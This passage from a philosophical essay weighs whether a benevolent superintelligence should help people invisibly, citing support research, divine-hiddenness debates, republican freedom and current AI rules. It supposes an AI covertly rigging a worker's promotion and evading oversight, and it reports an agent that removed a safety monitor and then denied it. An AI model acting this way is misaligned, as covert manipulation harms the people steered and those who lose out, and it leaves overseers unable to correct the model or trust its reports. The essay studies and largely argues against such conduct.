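The studies followed recipients for between a few minutes and a year. A superintelligence could help the same people from birth to death, and over that time a rare accident becomes likely. Suppose that it helps someone unnoticed once a day for fifty years, which is about 18,250 times, and that the chance of discovery each time is 1 in 10,000. The chance that the person finds out at least once is then:

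1 − 0.9999^18,250 ≈ 0.84

To bring that chance below 1%, the risk each time would have to be less than about 1 in 1.8 million. This calculation treats every occasion as independent, and a superintelligence might be careful enough to make the risk far lower than any figure chosen here. But millions of people would be receiving such help, and any one of them who noticed it could tell the rest.

The surest way to stay hidden is to do less. Tegmark thinks the protector god would let some preventable suffering happen to avoid becoming too obvious. He compares this with the film *The Imitation Game*, in which British codebreakers know in advance about German submarine attacks but act on only some of them, so that the Germans won't realise the code is broken. People would also have worse technology than they could have, because the AI could pass on only what they could plausibly have invented themselves.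 It might slow their progress so that its own technology stayed far enough ahead to escape detection.

These losses weaken premise 2, which assumes that hidden help gives the whole benefit. In the notation used earlier, open help is worth *b* − *c*. If a hidden helper can give only a fraction *f* of the help, its help is worth *f* × *b*, and hiding is better only when:

*c* / *b* > 1 − *f*

In the first bar-examination study, the harm of noticing, *c*, was 0.11 and the benefit of support, *b*, was 0.16, so *c*/*b* was about 0.69. At face value, a partner could have held back up to two-thirds of the comfort and still done better by going unnoticed. But this was comfort before an examination, where the benefit was small and the harm of noticing was nearly as large. A cure for cancer is worth vastly more than a kind word, and there is no reason to think that learning who found it would hurt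 vastly more. If noticing took away 1% of the benefit, a hidden helper that held back more than 1% of its help would do worse than an open one. So the more a superintelligence could do for people, the smaller the share of its help it should hold back to spare their pride.

A defender would say that a clever enough superintelligence need not hold back, because it could always disguise its help as luck. That may be possible when it prevents one war, but it is harder to believe that it could pass off the disappearance of cancer as luck when no doctor could explain it.

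### Why a loving God might hide

Philosophers of religion have long debated the similar question of why a loving God, if there is one, would leave so many people unsure that he exists. The philosopher John Hick answered that people need to begin at an "epistemic distance" from God, in a world that does not force God's existence on them. According to *A Modern Irenaean Theodicy*, an article on Hick's account of evil, he held that finding God takes an effort that people can't relax even when they think they have succeeded. Peped's *Evaluating Hick's idea of Epistemic Distance* cites his view that there would be something "inauthentic" about people's love or trust if God had made them unable to withhold it.

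According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Divine Hiddenness Argument against God’s Existence*, Hick thought people develop good characters by striving, which requires real choices between right and wrong. Richard Swinburne, another philosopher of religion, argues that if God were too obvious, the wish to please him and the fear of punishment would be so strong that doing good would hardly be a choice.

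This is a better reason than hurt pride for a superintelligence to hide itself. People under the benevolent dictator keep their objections to themselves because they know challenging it would be suicidal. If they didn't know it existed, they would speak more freely. But Hick's God also leaves hardship in the world, because people develop by facing it. A superintelligence that secretly solved everyone's problems would leave people uncertain whether it existed, but they would no longer have to strive. Hick's reasoning therefore supports a hidden helper only if it leaves most difficulties in place, and that would sacrifice much of the benefit claimed in premise 2.

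Kirk Lougheed, whose work the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, argues that if God exists but hides, people can still experience goods such as privacy, independence and autonomy. His claim is about experience, and a man who thinks nobody is watching him feels that he has privacy whether or not he does. Tegmark, too, describes the protector god as preserving the feeling of control. The studies of invisible support also measure mostly feelings, so they can't show whether feeling that one has these goods is enough, which is a question about premise 4.

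The Canadian philosopher J. L. Schellenberg takes the opposite view from Hick in *Divine Hiddenness*, arguing that perfect love is always open to a relationship with those it loves. People can't consciously take part in a relationship with someone they don't believe exists, so a perfectly loving God would make sure that everyone who was capable of such a relationship and not resisting it believed in him. Because many such people don't believe, Schellenberg concludes that there is no such God. He thinks a quiet sense of God's presence, suited to each person, would be enough for belief, without a spectacular sign. Similarly, a superintelligence could be known to exist without announcing everything it did.

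His reply to Hick and others bears on premise 2. He argues that people could have most of the goods that hiding is supposed to protect, such as courage and the chance to discover things, within an open relationship. God could still withdraw for a time, as he seems to do in what believers call the dark night of the soul. A superintelligence that everyone knew about could likewise step back and let people struggle. Tegmark gives an example in passing. In one part of the benevolent dictator's world, people can ask to be led close to certain discoveries rather than told them, so that they have the pleasure of finding the last step themselves. Much of what the AI does there goes unnoticed, but nobody has to believe anything false about who is in charge.

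Schellenberg's main argument transfers less well. He says that love is more than a "purely instrumental concern" with how well its objects are doing, but Premise 4 assumes only that the superintelligence is benevolent, which may mean no more than that kind of concern. An AI that wanted people to flourish, but did not want their company, could hide without inconsistency. A husband could not do the same for long, because his wife's knowing him is part of what he gives her. So the loss of closeness, one of the strongest reasons for partners to help openly, may matter little here. But people may turn out to want a relationship with such a system very much, as some already do with chatbots.

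### A valve and a promotion

Suppose a superintelligence has access to a city's computers and a standing goal of improving residents' lives. In March it works out that a valve at the main pumping station will fail in August and cut off 200,000 people's water. It moves the valve up the maintenance list, and a crew replaces it in May. Nobody notices the help, because the failure never happens.

The same system sees that Maria, who got the job she applied for, now wants to lead her team. Nine colleagues want the post too. The system predicts that she would lead the team well and be happier, but that her manager prefers somebody else. It steers an interesting project to her, sends her the easier customers, and puts her best report at the top of the manager's inbox on the morning of the decision. Maria gets the promotion and believes she won it on her own.

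Noticing the help would probably make some people feel incompetent, as premise 1 predicts, but not others. Residents who read about the valve would probably be relieved, or annoyed with the water company. The engineers who had missed it might feel worse. Maria would be mortified to learn that something had thought she would lose, had probably been right, and had fixed the result.

Hiding the help therefore achieves almost nothing for the residents. It spares the engineers some embarrassment, but it keeps them from learning that their inspections miss valves of this kind, so the company may go on inspecting badly. As long as the help stays hidden, Maria keeps the salary and the pleasure of having won, but she is misled about her own ability, like the daughter whose father arranged her job.

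The two cases also differ when the system tries to help everyone. It can keep the water running for 200,000 people at once, and one person's supply doesn't reduce another's. But if ten people want the same promotion, giving them all the same quiet advantages would roughly cancel out, so the system has to choose one. The other nine then lose because of a decision they know nothing about, made by a system they had no chance to persuade.

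*Free to Optimize*, an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, helps explain why the valve seems so much less troubling. Yudkowsky writes that judges follow old decisions even when they might make better ones. They do so because the law is meant to be predictable, so that people can sign contracts and plan ahead, rather than to make the world perfect. Running water is also predictable, and people plan their lives around it without needing to know who maintains the valves. Maria's workplace is supposed to be predictable too. She and her colleagues assume that good work improves their chances, and the system has quietly made that less true.

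Asimov's Machines keep the world fed and employed, but they also take a factory away from a man who opposes them.

Restricting the argument to help like the new valve, which does no one any obvious wrong, would not show why the help should go unnoticed. The residents had no pride at stake, so the system could have announced the repair in the water company's newsletter without losing anything. A defender needs cases in which knowing would hurt, such as Maria's. Knowing would hurt her because her promotion depended on the help, and she, her manager and the nine other candidates would want to know for the same reason.

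## Consent, correction and partial disclosure under a superintelligence

Even if unnoticed help did people the most good, a superintelligence might have reason not to give it. Premise 4 allows for this by requiring a benevolent helper to do the most good "unless a stronger reason forbids it". Philosophers have offered several such reasons, most of which count against hiding the whole practice of helping but only weakly against leaving a particular act unannounced.

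### Consent to help that nobody knows about

People can't accept or refuse help they don't know about. Maria never had the chance to say whether she wanted a system to steer good projects and easy customers towards her.

A defender of invisible support can reply that Maria would have said yes, and that a superintelligence would know it. Doctors reason similarly when they operate on an unconscious stranger. If the system can predict Maria's answer almost perfectly, asking her seems to add only embarrassment.

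But doctors presume consent only when a patient is unconscious and cannot be asked, and they ask once the patient wakes up. The system could ask Maria on any working day. It may also be predicting the answer to the wrong question, since she might want the promotion and welcome help in getting it, yet still object to anyone deciding for her.

OpenAI takes this view of its own models. According to the October 2026 version of its Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants undermines that person's agency, and it should not treat its forecast of a decision as a decision already made (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). The same objection applies to Bostrom's suggestion that a sovereign could simply do whatever people would have told a genie to do.

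Requiring everyone's consent to every action would be too strict. A city doesn't ask each resident before it replaces a valve, and if one refusal could stop the work, nobody could rely on running water. But residents do consent loosely to how the city runs its water supply, because they elect the council, can read its budget and can vote it out. A superintelligence whose existence was hidden would have no such consent. If residents had approved its existence and general role, it could replace the valve without telling anyone.

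### Mistakes nobody can see

People also correct those who help them. Suppose the city's system helps each of 200,000 residents once a day and judges correctly 99.9% of the time. It then makes 200 mistakes a day, or 73,000 a year, and none of the people affected knows there is anything to complain about.

A superintelligence could plausibly find its own mistakes with valves faster than residents would, since a pipe either bursts or doesn't. It is less likely to do so with mistakes about what someone values. For example, the system might quietly steer a lonely widower towards a social club. He goes every week and seems cheerful, but he would rather have spent the evenings at home with his records. His attendance is poor evidence of what he wanted, because the system brought it about. He could give better evidence than anyone else, but he doesn't know he was steered, so he doesn't know there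 is anything to report.

Nor can people check that a hidden helper is benevolent. Suppose they start out 90% confident that it is. If it hides perfectly, a benevolent system and a selfish one both give them nothing to see, so after ten quiet years they should still be 90% confident. Now suppose that the system works in the open, and that inspectors would catch a selfish one with a probability of 20% each year. A selfish system would pass ten inspections with a probability of 0.8^10, or about 0.11. After ten clean years, people's confidence should be:

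0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.11) ≈ 0.99

The 20% figure is invented, and it would be too high for a selfish system clever enough to behave well until inspectors relaxed their checks. With perfect hiding, the figure is zero.

If the builders settled the question before they switched the system on, that would justify, at most, the starting figure of 90%. It would not cover people born later, who would have to rely on the judgement of builders they had never heard of.

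### The kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that a person is free only if nobody dominates them, and that one party dominates another when it can interfere in the other's choices at will. A slave whose kind master never gives an order is still unfree, because the master could start giving orders at any time. By this standard, a superintelligence that could redirect anyone's life would dominate everyone, even if it treated them well and made no mistakes.

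Some of Pettit's critics, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, reply that freedom depends on how likely interference is, so a master who will almost certainly never interfere takes away very little freedom. This reply does little to defend hidden help, because a hidden helper interferes constantly, though kindly.

A better reply is that domination comes from power, and secrecy adds nothing to it. Tegmark's benevolent dictator rules openly and dominates people just as thoroughly. Secrecy may even spare people some of the burdens of living under a master. Pettit counts uncertainty and the need to stay on the master's good side among these burdens, and people who don't know they have a master feel neither.

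But Pettit does not object to all interference. Governments tax and fine people, and he thinks this need not be domination if people can effectively contest what the government does, for example in court or at an election. He requires this rather than everyone's consent, which no government could obtain. The benevolent dictator fails the test because people have no real hope of challenging it. A hidden helper also fails, since nobody can contest a decision they have never heard of. Openness is therefore necessary to avoid domination, but it is not enough if people cannot effectively challenge what they are told about.

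If a superintelligence had fixed goals, the people who chose them would have power over everyone who came later. A defender might compare such a system to a constitution because its goals could not change on a whim, but if the system were hidden, later generations could never ask to amend it.

### Whether the policy could survive an announcement

Immanuel Kant proposed a test for policies of this sort in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). An action that affects other people's rights is wrong if announcing the principle behind it would defeat its purpose. He applied the test to rebellion, which would fail if the rebels declared their intentions.

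A superintelligence could announce that it will sometimes help people without mentioning it, and still do so, so this policy passes Kant's publicity test. A policy of steering people's lives while making sure they never learn that anyone does would fail the test, because announcing it would tell them. Tax offices similarly announce that they check returns at random without saying whose will be checked next.

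In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls sets a related requirement. The people who choose principles for their society must choose ones that can be public, meaning that everyone knows them and knows that others accept them. Rawls was writing about a society's main institutions, and a system that influenced a city's water, jobs and medical care would surely count as one.

In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick argued that secrecy could make an otherwise wrong action right. Utilitarians judge actions by how much happiness they produce, and some actions do good only if nobody hears of them, because other people would copy them badly. Sidgwick added that this opinion should itself stay comparatively secret. Someone who favours hidden help can similarly argue that the publicity test makes people worse off for the sake of a principle.

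Bernard Williams mocked this position as "Government House utilitarianism", after the official residences of colonial governors. He objected to a ruling few knowing the real reasons for a policy while the population living under it does not. A superintelligence and its beneficiaries would fit that description better than any governor and colony did. A defender can point out that colonial governors were often neither wise nor kind, while the superintelligence is assumed to be both. But the people it governs cannot check that assumption, and they would have to trust the superintelligence with far more than any governor controlled.

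Sidgwick also expected that a community made up entirely of enlightened utilitarians would not need secrecy. His case for secrecy depended on ordinary people being unable to handle the truth. In the argument for invisible support, the truth people supposedly cannot handle is that they need help, but in the third speech experiment one reassuring sentence was enough to make open advice harmless.

Kant noticed that a policy can pass his publicity test and still be unjust, because a ruler with overwhelming power has no need to hide anything. A superintelligence could announce a terrible policy and carry it out anyway, so publicity does not make its power legitimate.

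### False beliefs about what keeps things running

Hidden help can mislead a whole society about itself, as it misled Maria about her ability. Suppose the city's system prevents every serious water failure for twenty years. Councillors see a reliable network and cut the maintenance budget, and young engineers go into other work. The network now depends on the system without anyone knowing it.

Hardly anyone understands what keeps a modern city running, and most people live well without knowing. Such ignorance may do no harm as long as the help continues. A superintelligence providing that help might let small failures happen so that engineers stay in practice.

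Invisible help becomes a problem when it stops or when people want to stop it. Residents who discovered the system and distrusted it would have to decide whether to switch it off without knowing what else it did. They might leave it on out of fear, or switch it off and lose their water. Not knowing how ordinary systems work is less dangerous because somebody usually knows how each part works.

### Arrangements between secrecy and constant announcement

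A superintelligence could disclose part of its help rather than hide or announce all of it. The table compares eight arrangements by whether they avoid implying that recipients are incompetent, let people refuse help, and let them correct mistakes. "Together" means people could refuse help or correct mistakes through a vote or a law, but not alone.

| Arrangement | Avoids the message of incompetence? | Allows refusal? | Allows correction? |
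|---|---|---|---|
| Complete secrecy | Yes, until someone finds out | No | No |
| General disclosure | Mostly, since it singles nobody out | Only together | Of the policy, but not of single acts |
| Advance consent | Mostly, if everyone gets the same question | Yes, for kinds of help | Hardly, since people can't see what followed |
| Opt-out | Mostly | Yes, at any time | Hardly, since it stops help but reveals no mistakes |
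| Record open on request | Until the person looks | Only of later help | Yes, if people look and the record is true |
| Independent auditors | Yes | No | Of patterns and broken rules |
| Limits on which matters the system may touch | Yes | Only together | No, though they prevent some mistakes |
| Itemised disclosure | Depends on the wording, every time | Yes, if the notice comes first | Yes |

No arrangement passes all three tests. Itemised disclosure does best on refusal and correction, but it could make people feel incompetent every day. It may also inform them poorly, because someone who gets forty notices a day will probably stop reading them.

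Many couples tacitly give each other advance consent, agreeing beforehand to help that will come unannounced. Such consent is easiest to respect when the person's later wishes match the earlier ones. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report, the October 2026 Model Spec includes the example of a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweet things on impulse and who now asks for a lava cake. OpenAI counts both placing the order immediately and refusing outright as violations. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would like to wait a little before deciding.

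Advance consent allows help to go unnoticed while the person still wants it, but the helper has to speak up when the person resists, which makes the help visible. A system that secretly made cake unavailable to hold someone to an old agreement to avoid it would be overruling them, like a spouse who clears out the biscuits.

Consent also covers only the person who gives it. Maria could agree to quiet help with her career, but not on behalf of the nine colleagues who wanted the same post. An agreement made at twenty is also a weak basis for help at sixty, and children would be born into the arrangement without having agreed to it, so the system would have to keep asking for consent.

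An opt-out works only if people use it, and people tend to stay with a default, so a low opt-out rate is poor evidence that they approve. A single resident cannot opt out of some kinds of help, such as a repaired water main. With help getting a job, people who opted out would have to compete with people who didn't, and many would feel unable to refuse.

If people can see the record on request, they can decide how much they want to know. Someone who would be mortified to read about her promotion doesn't have to look, and someone who suspects a mistake can check. But people have to trust the record. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, mentions that OpenAI had said one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. A helper that writes its own record could make similar false denials, and a superintelligence would be better at it.

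Independent auditors could compare a random sample of the record with other evidence, such as the water company's own logs. If one act in 1,000 broke the rules, a sample of about 3,000 acts would have a 95% chance of containing at least one violation. If one act in 10,000 did, the auditors would need a sample of about 30,000. At ten minutes per act, checking them would take 5,000 hours, or roughly three people's work for a year. This calculation assumes that auditors recognise a violation when they see one. That is its weak point with a superintelligence, which could give an innocent explanation that no human could fault.

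Auditors can find patterns that no individual would see, such as a system helping people in rich districts more often. They are less likely to notice that the widower would rather be at home. The rules on covert medicine deal with a similar gap by including someone who speaks for the patient. Auditors could likewise question a sample of residents, though only about help the residents were willing to hear about.

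Limits on subject matter can protect people other than the recipients, which the other arrangements cannot do. A city could allow unannounced help with pipes, traffic lights and disease outbreaks, but forbid it in elections, court cases, competitions for jobs and matters of belief. The boundaries would be hard to draw, because better traffic lights might get Maria to her interview on time and leave a rival stuck at a junction. A rule against help intended to affect the outcome of a competition would allow the traffic lights but forbid the well-timed report in her manager's inbox.

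### Whether general disclosure would keep the benefit

Bolger and Amarel wrote that people who receive invisible support probably know "in a global sense" that they are supported. A husband may not notice that his wife dealt with a difficult phone call, but he knows that she does such things. If Bolger and Amarel are right, couples who benefit from invisible support already have something like general disclosure, and a superintelligence that told people what kinds of help it gave, but not each instance, might keep most of the benefit.

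How much it kept would depend on how often people recognised particular acts. Let *q* be the proportion of helpful acts that the recipient recognises or correctly suspects. Each act is then worth *b* − *q* × *c* on average. In Bolger and Amarel's second speech experiment, *b* was 0.78 and *c* was 1.35. If a person recognised one act in five, the help would be worth:

0.78 − 0.2 × 1.35 = 0.51

That is about two-thirds of the full benefit. But general disclosure may lead people to suspect help where there was none. If the person wrongly suspected an equal number of ordinary events, and each suspicion hurt as much as noticing real help, the value would fall to 0.24, less than a third of the full benefit. These estimates of *b* and *c* are uncertain and come from students waiting to give a speech, so the calculation shows only that suspicion could matter as much as recognition.

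The outlook may be better than this, because *c* should be smaller for help that everyone receives, and general disclosure, unlike total secrecy, lets people believe that help is available.

But Bolger and Amarel guessed at what people know and did not measure it. Partners also learn that they have support by noticing some of it. A wife's confidence in her husband rests on years of meals, lifts and conversations that she was aware of, and a public announcement might not produce comparable confidence. If Gable and colleagues are right that people learn whom to count on from how others respond to them, a superintelligence would have to help openly some of the time for its announcement to be worth much.

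General disclosure would probably work for the valve, where the residents have no pride at stake, but spoil the promotion. If everyone at Maria's firm knew that the system sometimes arranged promotions, everyone promoted there would wonder whether they had earned it, including those the system had never helped. In competitions, people would benefit more from a credible announcement that the system does not intervene than from an announcement that it may.

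### Rules for today's AI systems

AI companies and lawmakers wrote their current rules on disclosure and oversight for today's systems, which answer questions and carry out tasks, not for a superintelligence that ran a society.

OpenAI does not want its models to act as sovereigns. In *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), it says that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal and not one its models should pursue autonomously. If they did, it argues, OpenAI would end up judging what is good for society on a very broad scale. The system that fixed the valve had benefiting humanity as a goal of its own.

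The October 2026 Spec adds a principle on oversight that no instruction in a conversation can override. 日本時事新聞 reports that a model must cooperate when authorised people monitor, correct, replace or stop it, and must not hide relevant information from them or evade monitoring, even indirectly. It must also accept that it can be wrong even when it feels certain, and it should express disagreement with a decision through legitimate channels. Asimov's Machines would violate nearly all of these requirements.

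The principle mainly protects overseers, though, and gives weaker protection to the recipients of help. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the Spec as saying that models should be truthful about what they know and do, and should strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI also wants its users to be able to learn the important rules behind a model's behaviour, which is a form of general disclosure. When a user who has said they want to learn a skill asks the model to do the task, the model should briefly explain the trade-off and let them choose. That would help the user avoid a false picture of their own ability like the one Maria has.

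The Spec does not require itemised disclosure. According to Mowshowitz, a model that uses what it remembers about a user should do so silently or naturally where possible, so a tip shaped by last month's conversation would be unlabelled help. But a model needs explicit and specific permission before causing side effects that burden the user much more than the request implies, or that affect other people in ways that go beyond social norms. Users have been able to override this rule only since October. The change matters for cases like Maria's, where the user gains and the people who lose are not in the conversation.

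The firmest commitments on the scale of a society are what OpenAI calls its red lines. Those in its *Model Spec* (2025) include keeping humanity in control of how people use AI and shape its behaviour, and not allowing anyone to use OpenAI's models for large-scale manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. Mowshowitz found them unchanged a year later. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

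*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the character Anthropic wants its model Claude to have, treats any influence that Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing as a sign that something has probably gone wrong. This is close to the condition that a helper should be ready to tell the truth if asked. It permits a tactful example and excludes most of what was done for Maria. But it relies on the model's own discomfort, and a system convinced that it was doing good might feel none. The rule therefore works better as a habit for a helper than as protection for the people being helped.

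Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. This rule does not require companies to disclose the help that the AI gives. It would not apply to the system that moved the valve up the maintenance list, because that system never dealt with the residents.

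Since February 2025 the Act has also banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions, but only where this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The harm can be to someone other than the person whose decision is distorted. Maria's nine colleagues could therefore argue that the system harmed them by manipulating her manager, though a court might not count a lost promotion as significant harm.

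From December 2027, employers who use AI to help decide promotions will have to tell the workers affected. The duty applies to employers who choose to use such a system, and nobody at Maria's firm made that choice.
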